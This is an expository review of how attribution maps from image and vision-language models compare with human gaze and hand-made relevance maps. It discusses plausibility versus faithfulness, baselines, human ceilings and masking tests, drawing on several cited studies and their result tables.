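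The table gives results on test images, with two attribution methods for ResNet-50. Score-CAM weights each feature map by masking the image with it and checking how the label's score changes. For the other two networks, the researchers used versions of relevance propagation, which divides up the label's score layer by layer, back to the image.

| Network and attribution method | Birds: correlation | Faces: correlation | X-rays: correlation | X-rays: Jensen–Shannon similarity | X-rays: accuracy |
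|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 78.5% |
| Vision transformer, relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 81.3% |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.01 | 0.82 | 63.6% |

The attribution method made a large difference on X-rays. ResNet-50's attribution maps had a correlation of 0.15 with the radiologist's gaze when made with Grad-CAM and 0.35 when made with Score-CAM, although the network's decisions were identical. On birds, the transformer matched gaze less well than ResNet-50, but the three types of network did not share an attribution method. The table therefore can't show whether the transformer used different evidence or whether relevance propagation produces different maps.

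Vision Mamba's map is the most similar to the radiologist's gaze by one score but has no correlation with it by another. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the map highlights the right regions with the wrong intensities. But we would expect a map that highlighted only the region where the radiologist looked to correlate positively with the gaze.

A simpler explanation would be that the map highlights nearly everything. Suppose a radiologist spreads her gaze evenly over half of an X-ray and never looks at the other half. An attribution map with the same value everywhere would have a Jensen–Shannon similarity to her gaze of 0.69, well above Grad-CAM's actual 0.55. Adding a little random speckle to the map would hardly change the similarity, and the correlation would be close to zero. This may not be what happened with Vision Mamba, whose maps Stefani and colleagues describe as sharply focused.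 They do not report scores for an even map or a centre-only map, which would help to settle the question.

All the gaze data for the X-rays came from one radiologist, who read 1,083 images, so there is no human ceiling, or measure of how closely radiologists' gaze patterns match each other. A network that matches this radiologist's gaze poorly might match another's better.

The high scores for birds and faces should also be compared with a centre baseline, because both usually fill the middle of the picture. For faces, the correlation was 0.68 even though people looked mostly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps were hottest around the mouth and cheeks. The 20 observers looked at the faces freely for three seconds, whereas the network had to name the emotion, so it could reasonably rely more on the mouth than they did.

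In a further test, the researchers kept most of the transformer's settings fixed while it learned to classify X-rays. Its Jensen–Shannon similarity to the radiologist's gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, which they describe as better interpretability. But its correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and its accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%.

### Words instead of image patches

Researchers can make the same comparison for text. An attribution method gives each word a score, for instance by deleting the word and recording how the model's answer changes. Researchers can compare these scores with the time readers spend on each word or with a rationale, a set of words that people mark as the reason for their answer.

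A rationale corresponds to the drawings in the experiment by Müller and colleagues, so it probably has similar strengths and weaknesses. People who judge that the sentence "The scan was not normal" indicates a problem would almost certainly mark "not", though many may have skipped it while reading. A model that relied heavily on "not" could therefore match the rationale well but match gaze poorly. However, people may mark the words that best justify their answer rather than those that led them to it.

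Studies of text also need their own version of the centre baseline. Readers look longer at long and rare words whatever the question, so an attribution map that favoured such words would match their gaze to some extent. A model's score is therefore more informative if it is higher than the score of a prediction based only on word length and frequency. To estimate the ceiling, researchers can compare one reader's gaze with that of others who had the same task, since a person looking for a date reads differently from one judging the tone of a review.

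### Models that learn from human gaze

Human gaze can also help train a model to identify the points it relies on. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used a laboratory tracker to record the eye movements of 58 people as they answered questions about charts, counted objects and searched crowded images. Most of the 7,109 recordings went into training.

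1. A large vision-language model received an image, a question and a list of the points where a person had looked. It wrote out reasoning steps with image coordinates. It could leave out points from the list and add others.
2. The same model checked the results and threw out those with wrong answers, repetition or contradictions.
3. A smaller model learned to imitate what was left, from the image and question alone.
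4. The smaller model then practised on other questions. The researchers rewarded it almost entirely for correct answers and gave it no gaze data at this stage.

For comparison, they trained other models in which the large model had no gaze data, had to use only points from the list, or had to explain every point on it.

To measure how well a model's points match human gaze, the researchers place a blurred spot on each point and add a thin, even background. This gives every place in the image a predicted density of fixations. They then average log₂(q(h)/u) over the human fixations, where q(h) is the predicted density at fixation h and u is the density of an even spread. A score of 1 bit means that the predicted density at the fixated places is, on average, twice that of an even spread.

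| Use of gaze in training | Accuracy after imitation | Bits per fixation | Accuracy after practice | Bits per fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| As a loose guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
| Only fixated points, some left out | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation explained | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |

After practice, the model loosely guided by human gaze was as accurate as the model without gaze, but it matched human gaze better. It scored 1.15 bits, or 58% of the human ceiling of 1.97 bits, while the unguided model scored 0.99 bits, or 50%. These scores mean that the guided model's points made fixated places about 2.2 times as likely as an even spread did, compared with about 2.0 times for the unguided model's points and 3.9 times for the human data.

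The ceiling of 1.97 comes from using half of the human fixations to predict the other half. In a related analysis of viewing order, the halves are the odd- and even-numbered fixations from a single viewing. If the researchers calculated the ceiling in the same way, it measures how well half of a person's fixations predict the other half from the same viewing. Another person's fixations would probably predict them less well, and the models would then be closer to the level of agreement between people than 50% and 58% suggest.

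The percentages also depend on treating an even spread of fixations as zero, and a centre-only guess would be a stricter baseline. One control suggests that centre bias matters less here than with photographs of single objects. A model trained on fixations that belonged to other images scored only 0.01 bits, but it should have scored higher if viewers shared a strong habit of looking at the middle.

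After imitation, the model that had to explain every fixation had the highest gaze score in the table but the lowest accuracy, so a closer match to gaze did not bring better answers. Sarch and colleagues found that this model tended to return to the same places and confuse itself. Practice without gaze data also brought the unguided model's points closer to human gaze, from 0.71 to 0.99 bits. Part of that gain may have come from naming more places, since its points fell near 52% of human fixations after practice, up from 38%. The guided model still covered more fixations when the researchers counted only the first ten points from each model, so its advantage did not come only from naming more places.

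The guided model also placed its points on or near the object it was describing more often than the unguided model did (84% of the time, compared with 80%). These figures come from another AI system, whose ratings agreed with those of two people about 90% of the time.

Letting the large model add points that nobody had looked at seems to have helped. After practice, the guided model was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one restricted to fixated points. Sarch and colleagues had allowed the extra points because people may not look directly at everything that supports an answer. But the large model also wrote the guided reasoning in one stage and the restricted reasoning in three, which may account for some of the difference.

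The score leaves out the order and length of fixations, so a glance counts as much as a two-second stare. It also leaves out the model's internal processing, because it uses only the points the model outputs.

Covert attention can lower the score of a model that correctly identifies everything a person used. Suppose a person looks at one figure in a crowd and counts three others out of the corner of her eye. A model that marks all four divides its prediction among four places, so the density at the figure she looked at is about a quarter of what it would be if the model had marked only that one. This would lower the model's score by up to 2 bits, which is more than the difference between an evenly spread prediction and the human ceiling.

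## What a match or mismatch with gaze says about a machine's explanation

Researchers who score an explanation against human gaze usually want to know whether it is good, which can mean either plausible or faithful. An explanation is plausible if people find it reasonable or would have used the same evidence themselves, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

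Agreement with gaze is direct evidence only about an explanation's plausibility. The people whose gaze is recorded know nothing about the model, and their eyes would move the same way whatever it did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also object to using correct answers supplied by people, since these reflect what a model ought to do. A gaze map also contains information only about people, though it is not a judgement.

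Recent work still blurs the distinction between resembling human gaze and being faithful to the network. Stefani and colleagues, who compared three types of image network, treat eye tracking as "ground truth" and call an attribution map's similarity to gaze "fidelity", a word that other researchers use for faithfulness. The networks learned without gaze data, so comparing the maps with gaze independently tests whether they look human, but not whether they describe the networks accurately.

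An unfaithful explanation can be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

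### Four reasons for a mismatch

In an invented example, a person and a model both say that a photograph shows a railway station. The person looks at the clock, the platform sign and the train, and notices the tracks and the roof in peripheral vision. She also looks at a dog, which doesn't affect her answer.

| Region | Did she use it? | Did she look at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Yes | Yes |
| Platform sign | Yes | Yes |
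| Train | Yes | Yes |
| Tracks | Yes | No |
| Roof | Yes | No |
| Dog | No | Yes |

Suppose the model relied on the same five regions as she did. An explanation that marks exactly those five is completely faithful, but its overlap with the gaze map is only 3/6, because the two share three of the six regions that appear on either. An explanation that copies the gaze map has an overlap of 1 with gaze, but only 3/6 with the regions that she and the model used. An evaluator who judged the explanations by their overlap with gaze would therefore choose the less faithful one.

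Suppose the model relied on the train, the tracks and a caption in the corner of the photograph. A faithful explanation would share only the train with the gaze map, giving an overlap of 1/6, while the copy of the gaze map would still score 1.

A mismatch can therefore arise in at least four ways.

- The model used evidence that the person did not use, such as the caption.
- The attribution method misreported what the model used. On chest X-rays, for instance, two methods gave quite different maps for the same decisions by the same network.
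- The person used something she did not look at, such as the tracks.
- The person looked at something she did not use, such as the dog.

A mismatch with gaze reveals something about how the model reached its answer only if the person and the model used different evidence. A similarity score cannot distinguish this from the other possible causes of a mismatch. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, and conclude that people and models have to use the highlighted areas in a task before anyone can interpret a mismatch.

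The format of the maps can add to the mismatch. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that people explore an image one fixation after another, while the models it tested process all 196 image locations at once. Processing every location at once may favour diffuse maps, even if people and models rely on the same things.

A match can mislead too. If the model relied on the caption but the attribution method tended to highlight large objects, the method's map might resemble the gaze map because it was wrong about the model. Even accurate maps show only where the evidence was. A person might recognise a cat by its shape and a model by the texture of its fur, and both maps would highlight the cat.

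### When human maps predict a model's behaviour

The best argument for using gaze comes from experiments in which human gaze maps predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own attribution maps did. Liu and colleagues had 49 people search 160 driving scenes for vehicles and another 27 people search a second set of 160. They treated the average gaze map for each scene as if it explained the output of YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN, two models that find and label objects in images.

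Deletion and insertion tests measure a heat map's faithfulness by changing the image. In a deletion test, a program gradually covers the areas the map marks as hottest and records how much the model's confidence falls. In an insertion test, it starts with a black image and reveals the hottest areas first. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion.

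The human maps did better than the attribution maps in most of the insertion tests, and also in deletion for YOLOv5s. For Faster R-CNN, two attribution methods seemed better in deletion, but Liu and colleagues distrust that result because the scattered highlights on those maps can distort the score.

The result reversed for image classifiers, whose attribution maps were more faithful than the human ones. Gaze from people explaining a label did better than gaze from people naming the object, perhaps because people need only enough evidence to decide when they answer quickly, but they need to look at everything relevant when they explain.

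Part of the human maps' advantage in object detection may come from the blur that researchers add to fixations. Liu and colleagues also developed an attribution method with eight adjustable settings, and tuning these to match gaze made its maps more faithful to the detectors. When they tested each part separately, smoothing accounted for nearly all of the gain. For YOLOv5s, the insertion score rose from 0.010 to 0.081 with smoothing alone and to 0.084 with the full method. For Faster R-CNN, smoothing alone did slightly better than the full method (0.132 against 0.129). Human gaze was therefore useful mainly for determining how much to smooth speckled maps.

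Gaze also helped little in judging individual explanations. Across images, an attribution map's similarity to gaze correlated with its insertion score at 0.18 for YOLOv5s and 0.09 for Faster R-CNN, so similarity accounted for about 3% and 1% of the variation in that score. The correlations with the deletion score were close to zero.

### Human maps made without an eye tracker

Human maps also did well in a test of a large vision-language model. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) presents an attribution method for models that answer questions about images in full sentences. Shen removed or restored the most highlighted patches of each image and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. In the table, a score of 1 means the model was as confident as with the intact image, and 0 means it was as confident as with a blurred one. Each score is an average over the removal or restoration of the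 top 30% of patches.

| Source of the map | Removing patches (lower is better) | Restoring patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.589 | 0.502 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| TMME, best earlier method | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 |

The human maps also came first when Shen changed only the top 5% or 15% of patches. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected these maps for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* by giving online workers a blurred image and a question and having them sharpen parts of the image with a mouse. The maps therefore do not record gaze, although Shen refers to "human fixations" in one example.

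Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the one that worked best, workers also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough regions for someone else to answer the question. Other people who then saw the partly sharpened images answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals.

Shen's restoration test also starts with a blurred image and measures which patches bring back the answer. The workers had solved almost the same problem for a human viewer, so their maps' success is not surprising. This is good evidence that deliberate selections by people who know the answer can identify information a model needs, but it is little evidence of where people look while working out an answer themselves.

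The way workers made the maps also complicates one of Shen's examples of a mismatch. Asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, the model correctly said clay. GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines, while the human map highlighted the player. Shen concludes that the model found different but equally valid evidence. However, workers could probably see the orange surface in the blurred image, and they had a reason to sharpen as little as possible, so they may have relied on the surface too without sharpening it.

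### Predicting a model is different from recording its reasoning

Liu and colleagues conclude that people and object detectors may use similar features. That is plausible for their task, because both a person and a program need the part of the image that contains a car in order to find it. People can therefore produce a good map of which parts of the image matter without sharing any of the model's processing.

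The gaze map for each driving scene was also the same for both detectors. If YOLOv5s relied on a car's wheels and Faster R-CNN on its outline, one map could not describe both correctly. Because the map records human gaze, it would not change if a detector missed a car or reported one that wasn't there. It therefore can't explain a model's mistakes, which are what people most need explained.

Training can also bring a model's explanations closer to gaze. In the experiment by Sarch and colleagues, the model that learned from gaze as a loose guide listed its points in a more human order. On a measure of how closely both place and order match human fixations, it scored 0.172, while the model trained without gaze scored 0.103. One half of the human fixations scored 0.19 against the other half. But the guided model had learned from examples that put points in roughly these places, so it could have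 learned to list them without depending on them for its answer. To find out, researchers would have to change the image at those points and see whether the answer changed.

### People and a model looking at the same fragments

Müller and colleagues asked people and a network to classify the same fragments of 60 photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes from the earlier experiment. For each photograph, they made four versions that showed only the most important 5% of the image and covered the rest in black. One version used the gaze-pointing data from that experiment, and another used the drawings. The other two used attribution maps of the network, made with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, which scores whole segments of an image instead of separate pixels.

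Twenty-four people saw a label, such as "lighthouse", followed by a fragment, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. Another 24 did a harder version in which a wrong label always came from the same kind of scene, so a fragment of a lighthouse might follow the word "windmill". The table shows the results of the harder version for lighthouses and windmills, and the share of fragments for which the network ranked the correct label in its top five.

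| Source of the visible 5% | People's errors | Correct label in the network's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 80% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% |

The scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, because people chose between two answers and the network chose among 365 labels, but the order of the rows is. People did equally well with gaze and drawings, while the network did far better with drawings than with gaze or even its own attribution maps.

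The gaze and drawing fragments overlapped considerably, so the network's difficulty with the gaze fragments doesn't show that it did not use the places where people looked. Müller and colleagues suspect that it struggled with the form of the fragments. Gaze produces scattered blobs, and the black mask gave them sharp edges. People could ignore the edges, but the network had learned from whole photographs. The researchers suggest testing this by gradually fading the image around each place people looked, or by cutting an attribution map into similar blobs.

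The results also depended on fragment size. With 5% of the image visible, the network never put the correct label for an indoor scene in its top five, whatever the source of the fragment, while people made errors on only 6 to 16% of trials in the harder version. People had the most trouble with these scenes when the fragments came from XRAI. Yet when more than 30% of the image was visible, the network put the correct label in its top five about 90% of the time with XRAI fragments, the best result of any source.

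These results show that gaze is a poor substitute for an explanation of this network. They also show that removal tests can be misleading, because a model may fail on an image that contains the right evidence in an unfamiliar form. The ranking of the methods may not hold for other photographs or networks, because the study used only 20 photographs of each kind and one network.

### More plausible maps from a model that has barely changed

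If human maps are a good standard, training a model to produce maps that look more human should make it rely on better evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by training models to name garments whose pictures had been placed on unrelated photographs. In some training sets, a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image often went with the right answer, so a model could use that shortcut instead of the garment. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the garment 95% of the time.

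The models learned to use the shortcuts, and their accuracy fell when the shortcuts no longer matched the garments. Dembinsky and colleagues tried two main ways of correcting the models, both using an outline of each garment. Some methods rewarded a model for attribution maps that stayed inside the outline. Another also trained the model on images with everything outside the garment removed.

Rewarding better-looking maps raised the share of the attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when there was no reliable shortcut. Training on the isolated garments raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked better against squares and backgrounds, which the researchers could remove without damaging the garment, than against tints.

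The researchers checked what the models relied on by showing them either the garment alone or the shortcut alone. Models with more plausible maps did not necessarily rely less on shortcuts. In one case, combining methods made a model more accurate and more reliant on the garment, and made its maps more plausible but less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had increased the maps' emphasis on the garment more than the model's reliance on it. Before the correction, a map that highlighted the coloured square could look wrong to a person even though it accurately showed what the model relied on.

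The experiment used artificial images and garment outlines, so it does not show how often training on gaze would have the same effect. But an evaluator who measured only the match with a human map would have the same problem, because the score can improve without the model changing much.

### Changing the image for people and models alike

Researchers can test whether a region of an image affected an answer by removing the region and asking again. Doing this with both people and models lets them compare what each depends on without treating either as the standard. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covered about a third of each of 200 images in three different positions. Vision-language models and sixty online workers described the masked images, and the researchers compared these descriptions with descriptions of the intact images.

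In the railway example, covering the tracks might make both the person and the model less accurate. Explanations of both decisions should then include the tracks, even though the person never looked at them. If covering the caption changed only the model's answer, the model would have used evidence that the person did not. If the attribution map had left out the caption, the attribution method would also be at fault.

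Hiding a region tests whether an answer depends on it. Researchers can also reveal only some regions to test whether they are enough for an answer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and networks saw images with between 1% and 100% of the most important parts of the object visible. *BubbleView* (2017) describes the "bubbles" technique, in which people see an image through small windows in random places and researchers infer from their performance which places matter. This technique requires many trials but no prior map of importance.

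Some features occupy the same part of an image, so covering that part cannot isolate one of them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested people and networks on 50 images from each of 16 categories, either intact or with shape, texture or colour suppressed. Dividing accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on the originals shows how much each group depends on each feature. This method could reveal that a person and a model use different features of the same cat, which a pair of heat maps could not.

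The tests support causal claims only about the changes the researchers made, and the choice of mask can affect the results. According to *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025), a mask that follows an object exactly may leave a recognisable silhouette, while a rectangular one may also hide the object's neighbours. If the clock and the sign would each be enough to identify the station, removing only one may change nothing, so researchers also need to remove both together.

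Masking tests on a model are limited mainly by computing time. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that masking every position at three patch sizes took about two hours per image across 60 versions of its models. With people, the main difficulty is recruiting enough participants, because someone who has seen one version of an image may remember what the mask hides in another.

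### Finding out what people used without looking

A gaze-contingent display can test whether people benefit from seeing things they are not looking at, as it did when researchers hid the snack people were not looking at. If people do worse when they can see only the area around their gaze, an ordinary gaze map leaves out something useful. The method requires a fast, accurate eye tracker and can change how people search, and people can still use what they remember from earlier glances. *BubbleView* has people click to reveal parts of a blurred image. This is cheaper and needs no eye tracker, but clicking is slower and more deliberate than looking.

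Brief displays support the narrower claim that people can get the answer without moving their eyes. They are easy to run, but they do not show which part of the image people used or what they would learn from a longer look. Researchers can combine them with a change in the task. Kang and colleagues also compared gaze maps of three to five people per item with attribution maps of several models. In the two examples they show, gaze was spread out when people saw the image before the question, and concentrated on the relevant region when they knew the question first. Comparing the same people under both conditions reveals an effect of the task that a single gaze map would miss. However, the maps are rough because the study recorded gaze with a webcam and had so few people per item.

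To test for covert attention itself, researchers need an attention probe, such as the letters that Li and colleagues flashed during a choice. A probe gives evidence of where people's attention was at one moment, but not of whether what they attended to affected their answer. A full map of attention would take many trials, and the flashes may themselves draw attention.

Asking people to mark what mattered costs much less than recording their gaze. Das and colleagues collected maps of relevant regions for nearly 60,000 question-image pairs from about 800 workers. People may mark things they saw without looking directly at them, and leave out places they checked and rejected. The marks are evidence of what people consider relevant, or sufficient for an answer, which may differ from what they used. Recording the same people's gaze helps identify the differences. Regions that people mark but do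 not look at, or look at but do not mark, are worth covering in a removal test.

### Baselines for a match

Maps that people make by hand need a centre baseline and a human ceiling, just as gaze maps do. Das and colleagues found that a map highlighting only the centre had a rank correlation of 0.458 with their human maps, while different people's maps had a correlation of 0.623 with each other. GLIMPSE's maps scored 0.250 on part of the same collection. The figures are not strictly comparable because Shen averaged several people's maps for each question, but the centre map would be a demanding baseline.

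As with the chest X-rays, correcting for the centre reversed a ranking. In the study by Das and colleagues, a program that predicted where people look in any picture, whatever the question, scored 0.497, while the best model trained to answer the questions scored 0.264. After the researchers removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre, the program fell to −0.063 and the model to 0.114, so only the model still showed some relation to what people had marked.

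A centre map or an outline of the objects takes almost no computation. A human ceiling takes more work, because several people have to view each image. These comparisons support the claim that a match is specific to the image and the question, but not the claim that the explanation is faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers should run the same baselines through the deletion and insertion tests. If an outline of the vehicles predicted the detectors' confidence as well as gaze did, Liu and colleagues could have used the outline instead of eye tracking.
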